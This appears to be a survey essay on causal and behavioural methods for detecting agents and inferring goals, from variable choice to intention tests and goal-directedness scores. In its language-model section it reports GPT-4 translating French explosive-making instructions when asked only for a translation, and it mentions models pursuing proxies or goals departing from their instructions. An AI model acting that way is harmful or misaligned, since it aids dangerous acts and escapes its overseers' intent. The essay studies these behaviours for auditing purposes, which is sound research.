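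Mechanisms can form loops, which makes them harder to drop. In the job market, removing the workers' rule would leave an arrow from the firm's rule to itself, which Kenton and colleagues never allow. Removing both rules means replacing them with the equilibrium they reach, but the job market can have several equilibria, so there may be no single replacement. Dropping part of a loop is safe only if the dropped equations have exactly one solution for each setting of everything else.

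Kenton and colleagues refer readers to Evans (2016) for marginalising ordinary Bayesian networks and to Bongers and colleagues (2021) for models with loops. They leave a general treatment for game graphs to future work, giving only the bandit derivation as an example. They also warn that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds agents. This is in tension with Kenton's later expectation that merging variables would preserve agency. That expectation must have limits, since merging every variable in the mouse example into one would leave nothing to vary and no agent to find.

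Modellers may want a simplification to preserve different things. Oliehoek (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, shows how to eliminate hidden parts of the state from problems with several decision-makers without any loss in value. The simplified model is good enough for an agent that wants to choose well. But an experimenter who wants to know what the agent is pursuing may still need the eliminated variables, because a means and its end must both be in the model before the experimenter can break the link between them.

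### Practical rules for choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues recommend starting with the aspects of a system that matter to the analysis, either because an agent might use them to influence something or because they are valuable in themselves. A content recommender's posts and its users' preferences are examples. Their other requirements are easiest to see from choices that break them:

| Requirement | A choice that breaks it |
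|---|---|
| It is clear how to measure and set the variable and its mechanism | How often a well-trained mouse finds the cheese |
| The values cover every possible outcome | "Left" and "right", if the mouse sometimes stays in the middle |
| No two values can hold at once | "On the right" and "next to the cheese" as two values of one variable |
| No value of one variable rules out a value of another | The mouse's position, and its distance from the right-hand square |
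| The variable is either object-level or a mechanism | A policy drawn among the actions, as in the diagram by Langlois and Everitt |

The first requirement excludes variables that are easy to measure but can be set in several ways. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which includes LDL, generally considered harmful, and HDL, generally considered protective. Raising either one raises the total, so raising the total has no definite effect on health. This ambiguity remains even in a study with no confounding or random error.

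The same problem arises with the well-trained mouse. Depending on the ice and the cheese, it can find cheese 70% of the time by always going right or by always going left. Setting the success rate to 70% therefore doesn't determine what the mouse will do, and two laboratories following the same instruction could draw different arrows.

Kenton and colleagues take the fourth requirement, logical independence, from Halpern and Hitchcock (2010). Leave-one-out discovery needs it because the procedure sets variables in every combination, and logically dependent variables make some combinations impossible. For example, an experimenter cannot place a mouse in the right-hand square and also two squares away from it. One variable may still causally determine another. The mouse's position can fully determine whether it gets cheese, as long as the experimenter can override that connection by giving it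 cheese.

These rules belong to an older debate about interventionism, the theory that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions depending on the variables used. He assumes that some choices of variables are better than others and defends several criteria for making them. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2003 version of interventionism lacks effective constraints on variables, and so can't explain why the broad explanations of biology or economics are sometimes better than more detailed ones.

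Her complaint has some merit here. The requirements in the table rule out badly formed variables, but the thermometer's three frames satisfy all of them. Only Kenton and colleagues' advice to include what matters could help someone choose between those frames, and what matters depends on the question that person wants to answer.

### Mathematical models and physical systems

In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one reader objected that the paper switches between a mathematical frame and a physical one. In a mathematical model or a simulation, someone has written down every mechanism and can change any of them, and the model determines the interventional distributions. In the world, an animal or a machine produces the data, and somebody has to carry out each intervention. The reader argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can set it and people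 know it only through the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the reader's view, the modeller then has only a belief about the mechanism, and an arrow should run from the observed behaviour to that belief.

Kenton and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that any causal model has to assume a specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable, and that theirs extends this assumption to mechanisms. Such procedures exist for the mouse, since the experimenter can grit the floor or move the cheese and then wait. But no one can rerun evolution in a different world, so if a spinal reflex is treated as a decision by evolution, a mechanised graph of it is a hypothesis about what would have happened. The objection is right about cases like the reflex, but it does not show that the mouse's mechanisms are imaginary.

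The same reader also questioned the assumption that mechanisms stay fixed during a run, an assumption that is dangerous for agents that reflect on their own policies. If a shop cheats a customer once, the customer may never go back, and a shop that knows this can take it into account when planning. The cheating changes the customer's decision rule during the run, so Algorithm 1 would stop with an error once the experimenter tested for such a change. The experimenter can either end the run when the cheating happens or treat it as something the customer observes before the next decision. Both fixes change the frame, and the algorithm does not determine which frame to choose.

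### Whether agency is arbitrary or relative to a question

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point about labels to agency in general. They start from a definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that nobody can judge any of these properties without first making a commitment:

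| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separateness | A boundary | A learning program could include its whole neural network and random-number generator, or only the last few layers |
| Originating its actions | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables | The frames of Kenton and colleagues |
| Having a goal | A principle for which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
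| Adapting | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy reacts to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input |

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to them. They present the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They do not settle how to choose a frame, but mention that a principle could favour those with more predictive or explanatory power.

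For the second row, they rely on Kenton and colleagues to claim that one plausible choice of variables sometimes identifies an agent while another refutes its presence. The thermometer doesn't show this, because all three frames contain one decision and one utility. The mouse comes closer, since recording only its choice yields no agent. But "refutes" seems too strong, because an experimenter who records one variable can't run the tests at all, and one who runs them in a larger frame would find the agent.

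Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a related point about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They mainly criticise the measure proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which scores how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given utility. They argue that such a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, and can't reveal an objective property of the system. Much of their argument depends on how specifically a goal is described. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. For every description of a goal there is a slightly more specific one, and the same behaviour may fit both.

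Rajcic and Søgaard also look for goals inside models. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise a goal in too many ways for it to leave a recognisable trace. This result is about reading raw weights and has little bearing on experiments that change the consequences of actions and watch for a response.

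The best case for calling agency arbitrary combines these arguments. The rules for choosing variables allow many frames, nobody has defended a principle for choosing among them, and the number of agents and their goals depend on the frame. Someone who wants to deny that a company's software pursues a certain outcome could leave that outcome out of the model and still follow every other rule.

The best argument for the other side is that the choice of variables sets the question, but the experiment still determines the answer. Once someone has chosen the variables and the ways of setting them, the broken thermostat is not an agent, because its behaviour responds to nothing, and no one can credit it with a goal of 20°. Experiments can also distinguish between finer descriptions of a goal. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or relief from hunger, the experimenter can add hunger to the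 model and replace the cheese with a replica that tastes the same but never fills the mouse. If the mouse loses interest after enough trips, the cheese was only a means. A further experiment could test for a preference between brands, and there will always be more questions to test, but that doesn't make any one answer arbitrary.

Causal claims in general may also depend on the choice of variables. Woodward first defined causation relative to a set of variables and later dropped this condition from his broadest notion of a cause. Parkkinen (2022), in *Variable relativity of causation is good*, concludes that Woodward should have kept it. If Parkkinen is right, agency's dependence on the choice of variables is no more troubling than that of the causal arrows used to identify it.

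The second case is stronger when someone can explain how the answers from two frames fit together. This is easy for the thermometer, because the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what each T̃ refers to. For the actor-critic system, Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a coarser model with one agent can correctly stand in for the two-agent model. No general method exists for translating between frames, so for an unfamiliar system it may be impossible to tell whether two answers really conflict or address different questions. Publishing the list of variables, including those considered and left out, would at least let a critic add the missing outcome and repeat the tests.

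The model's boundary is the hardest choice to settle by experiment. No measurement shows whether a thermostat's designers belong in the model, but the purpose of the inquiry often settles it. A tenant with a rewired heater should leave the designers out, while someone who wants to know why thermostats suit the heaters they come with should include them.

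## Inferring decisions from behaviour when mechanisms cannot be changed

The tests described so far require someone to change a mechanism and let the system adapt, whatever frame the modeller chooses. Often this isn't possible. A biologist may have only recordings of an animal, and an outside auditor may be able to run a trained model but not retrain it. Behaviour under fixed rules could come from either an agent or a device, so any method that does without these experiments has to add an assumption to replace them.

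### Agents and devices

One approach is to ask which kind of description predicts the behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. They take the contrast from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a system by its mechanics from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. An observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half, then updates by Bayes' rule:

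P(agent | behaviour) = L_agent / (L_agent + L_device),

where L_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible goals, and L_device is their probability averaged over the possible mappings. A long mapping can fit almost any behaviour, so it gives little probability to each one in particular. A simple goal that fits therefore wins if the equivalent mapping would be long. A network trained to play Go is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its list of weights. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

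Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models have four goals, one for each balloon, and make occasional mistakes. In the device models, the next move depends on the last move and on what is in the cell ahead. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

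| What the triangle does | Device (−ln L) | Agent (−ln L) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 0.999 |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | under 0.001 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Agent models that allow the goal to change scored 30.30 on this path and device models scored 64.49. Lower scores are better, so the triangle counted as an agent. Agent models with a fixed goal scored 92.14, so if the observer had considered only those, the triangle would have counted as a device.

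Kenton and colleagues object that the approach has trouble with systems that have very few actions and with systems that are optimal by accident. The mouse on the ice shows how serious the first problem is. It has two actions and observes nothing. If it goes right on k of n trips, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give

L_agent = L_device = 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trips out of n. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, whatever it does and however long anyone watches. With only two actions, a tendency to go right is the same thing as a tendency to pursue a goal on the right.

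An observer can learn more from a mouse that can see the cheese. Suppose it goes to the cheese on all 20 trips, ten with the cheese on the right and ten with it on the left. The agent model explains all 20 trips with one tendency, so L_agent is 1/21. The device model uses a separate tendency for each side, so L_device is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability of an agent rises to 0.85, but it would also be 0.85 for a clockwork mouse whose light sensor steers it towards the cheese.

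Orseau and colleagues also consider a richer set of devices, consisting of every computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. This creates a different difficulty, because any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a program that works out the best action for a goal, which increases the length by only a fixed amount. They suggest also penalising programs for running time, so that the rewritten agent again gets less weight.

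### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also builds on Dennett but replaces the probability of being an agent with a score. For a system that makes one decision among N actions, the score of its policy π with respect to a utility U is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(D)] + ln N.

Here π_β is a model policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). With a large β it nearly always picks the best action, with β = 0 it picks at random, and with a negative β it favours bad actions. The formula finds the β that best predicts the system's behaviour and measures how much better that prediction is than a random guess. MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness. π_β is the most random of all policies with the same expected utility, so using it requires no assumption about the system beyond how much expected utility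 it achieves.

Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 = 0.69, the highest score possible with two actions.

If the utility is unknown, the analyst chooses the variables that the system might care about and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. When the only such variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the analyst needs to consider just three cases: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

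For systems that act over many steps, an algorithm computes the model policy, raises β if the system gets more utility than the model policy, lowers β if it gets less, and repeats. If the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm also adjusts the network's parameters. This search can get stuck before it reaches the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

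The experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner, and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. They scored optimal policies for goals of one to four squares.

| Size of goal in squares | Score with the true reward | Score with an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

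Larger goals are easier to reach, so reaching one is weaker evidence of trying to, and the scores in the middle column mostly fall as the goal grows. The scores in the last column stay high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts this behaviour better. In the first row, the search for an unknown utility scored lower than the true reward. A complete search over functions that included the true reward would have scored at least as high, which illustrates why the result is only a lower bound.

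Random moves reduce the score quickly. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 with the true reward and 26.1 with an unknown utility. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9.

### The mouse that is stuck at "right"

For the mouse on the ice, with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right is better by 0.40, so the model policy goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4β)). This probability approaches 1 as β grows, and a live mouse that always goes right scores 0.69. The clockwork mouse with jammed steering also always goes right, so it gets the same score.

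One might hope to separate them by computing the score again after moving the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests using interventional distributions in this way but leaves it to future work. For these two mice it would not help without a further change:

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live mouse | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clockwork mouse | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clockwork mouse, signed score | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

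At q = 0.1 the clockwork mouse always makes the worse choice, but it scores as high as if it always made the better one, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions a signed version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. The signed score stays positive for the live mouse but becomes negative for the clockwork one at q = 0.1. The analyst also has to use the same utility function throughout, because the clockwork mouse would look perfectly goal-directed if the function favoured cheese at q = 0.9 and penalised it at q = 0.1.

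A high score in one environment therefore shows that a goal predicts the system's behaviour there, but not that the system would change its behaviour to keep pursuing the goal. The score also does not depend on how much is at stake. At q = 0.51, going right is better by only 0.01, but a mouse that always goes right still scores 0.69, because a larger β makes up for the smaller difference.

The score doesn't separate means from ends either. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. The mouse therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' value test separates the two, but only because the experimenter can stop the mouse's position from affecting the cheese.

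Rajcic and Søgaard raise cases in which the mouse's choice makes no difference. If the grid has no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random wandering is as good as any other strategy. They argue that the measure then can't distinguish pursuing a goal from having no chance of affecting it. The formula gives every policy a score of zero in both cases, so the measure does not produce a false positive. But a mouse that would run to any cheese it could find also scores zero in an empty grid, so a low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal.

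### Guaranteeing the outcome

An observer who can make an outcome happen regardless of what a system does can check whether the system still acts to bring it about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this test to define intention. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay regardless, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. So he intended to get the payment and did not intend to destroy the car.

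Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system adopts in environment M. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome guaranteed).

Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. A donor may give to charity both to help people and to impress friends, and may still give if one of these is guaranteed to happen anyway. The full definition therefore guarantees a set of outcomes together, and requires that guaranteeing any smaller set would not change the policy. It also guarantees each outcome only in circumstances where the original policy would have produced it.

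The observer does not need to know the system's utility, and needs one change for each suspected set of outcomes rather than one for every combination of mechanisms. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with a definition based on the system's own beliefs and utility if the system chooses an optimal policy in every environment and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

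The mouse can easily violate the second condition. If it is certain to get the cheese either way, left and right are equally good. A mouse that goes right whenever its choice makes no difference will continue to go right, and the test will not detect its intention to get the cheese. One remedy is to make going right slightly tiring. The mouse will still go right when getting the cheese depends on its choice, but it will go left when the cheese is guaranteed.

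The test also counts means as intended, as Ward and colleagues want. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already supplied them. An intended outcome therefore need not be a utility in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained on these levels ran to the end even when they put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for that behaviour on its own. A different agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by the test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that checking every possible set of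 outcomes would be infeasible.

### Tests on language models

With a language model, the experimenter can guarantee an outcome by editing the prompt, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, this change shows that the model had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

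They also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said the word but continued if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards "monkey" and changed tactics once the user said it.

Another result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when the user asked only for a translation, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions the first time, or that naming the explosive may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

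The edit guaranteed the outcome but also revealed what the text was about. A better comparison would name the explosive in both prompts and vary only whether the user already knows how to make it. These demonstrations cover only a few conversations, so they show how to apply the test rather than how reliable it is.

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, and such a failure is not evidence about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Everitt and co-authors proposed in 2025 to account for this in language models. It estimates a model's capabilities in controlled settings, works out the best performance those capabilities allow, and compares this with the model's performance on the full task. For example, the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19 on the maximum-entropy measure, but if its sense of smell is right only 80% of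 the time, it is doing as well as it can. The method depends on measuring every relevant ability, because if a model lacked an ability that was not measured, its poor performance would look like a lack of effort.

Other researchers read the reasoning that language models write out and look for goals that depart from the models' instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this relies on the readers' judgement, and that it is unclear how often the staged situations would arise in real use.

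### Recovering an agent's causal model from its choices

If an experimenter already knows which variable is the decision and what the agent wants, the agent's choices can reveal the rest of the causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for an agent that chooses well under a large set of changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Each change fixes or transforms the value of a variable, and the experimenter can mix changes, making each with some probability. The experimenter can then work out the probabilities in the causal model from the points at which the agent's best choice switches.

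A mouse on a dry floor is enough to show how this works. It goes to one side and gets the cheese if the cheese is there. The cheese is on the right with probability q, which the mouse knows and the experimenter doesn't. The experimenter now moves the cheese to the left with probability m and otherwise leaves it alone, so it ends up on the right with probability (1 − m)q. A mouse that knows m will switch from right to left when this falls to one half, which gives

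q = 1 / (2(1 − m)).

If the mouse switches at m = 4/9, then q = 0.9. Suppose the room has a lamp that may affect where the cheese goes. The mouse switches at m = 4/9 when the lamp is fixed on and at m = 1/6 when it is fixed off. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.6 when it is off, so the experimenter can tell that the lamp affects the cheese's position by watching only which way the mouse goes.

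Richens and Everitt show that in almost all cases this approach recovers the graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility, including variables that the agent doesn't observe. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

We can infer only an approximate answer from an agent that makes small losses. If the mouse tolerates a loss of 0.1, a switch at m = 4/9 shows only that q is between 0.81 and 0.99. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the error grows in proportion to the loss, and that the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. They demonstrate the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well under such changes.

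The choices directly reveal the model that the agent acts on. A mouse that wrongly believed q was 0.8 would switch at m = 3/8, and the experimenter would infer that q was 0.8. The inferred model matches the real environment only to the extent that the agent chooses well in it.

The theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the decision affects the utility through the environment, such as that of the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects the cheese only through its position. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, makes this extension. The method also can't determine whether a variable is a decision. A clockwork mouse never switches, so an experimenter who wrongly labelled its movement a decision would learn nothing about the cheese.

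### What behaviour in one environment rules out

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an auditor who has seen a system in only one environment can infer about its choices in others. The paper assumes that the system maximises expected utility and that its beliefs about the effects of each action match what happens in the observed environment. Even then, several causal models may fit the data but imply different best actions after the environment changes.

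In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is favourable in 40% of patients. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half do well with treatment 0. If a second drug makes everyone's blood pressure favourable, which treatment will the AI consider better?

The data show what happens to the 40% whose blood pressure was already favourable, but the AI might believe anything about how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure.

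| | Patients who do well, known part | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Treatment 1 could be worse by as much as 0.4 or better by as much as 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice. If blood pressure had been favourable in 90% of patients, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would have been worth at least 0.90 and treatment 0 at most 0.55, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. In general, prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

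Watching the system in several environments narrows the range, but weaker assumptions widen it. In Bellot and colleagues' calculation, the largest possible disadvantage of treatment 1 grows from 0.4 to 0.55 if the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the observed probabilities. It could be as large as 0.64 if the AI pursues a proxy that is favourable at least 90% of the time when the real outcome is. They also prove that no choice can be ruled out when the AI knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how.

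These bounds assume that the system is an agent. An observer who applied them to the clockwork mouse would predict that it goes left once the cheese is always on the left, and would be wrong. The other methods fail in different ways when their assumptions do not hold:

| Method | Data needed | Assumption | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | A record of inputs and actions, and a model of the environment | The candidate goals and mappings include good descriptions of the system | Probability that the system is an agent | Counts a device that is optimal by accident as an agent; undecided when there are few actions |
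| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | Behaviour, and the ability to run other policies in the environment | A goal-seeking system is as random as its level of success allows | A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour | Gives a live mouse and a clockwork one the same score |
| Behavioural intention | Behaviour before and after guaranteeing an outcome | The system chooses optimally and drops a policy that no longer gains anything | Outcomes that the system intends | Misses an intention when choices tie; misreads a response to the wording of a prompt |
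| Comparing performance with capability | Results in controlled settings and on the full task | The controlled settings measure every relevant ability | How fully the system uses its abilities | Mistakes a missing ability for a lack of effort |
| Responses to many shifts | Choices under many known changes, and the utility | The agent chooses nearly optimally under each change, and its decision does not affect the environment | The causal model that the agent acts on | Leaves out weak causal links |
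| Bounds from observed environments | Actions and outcomes in one or more environments | The agent maximises expected utility, and its beliefs fit the observed effects | Choices that the agent will not make elsewhere | Often too wide to rule anything out; wrong if the system is a device |
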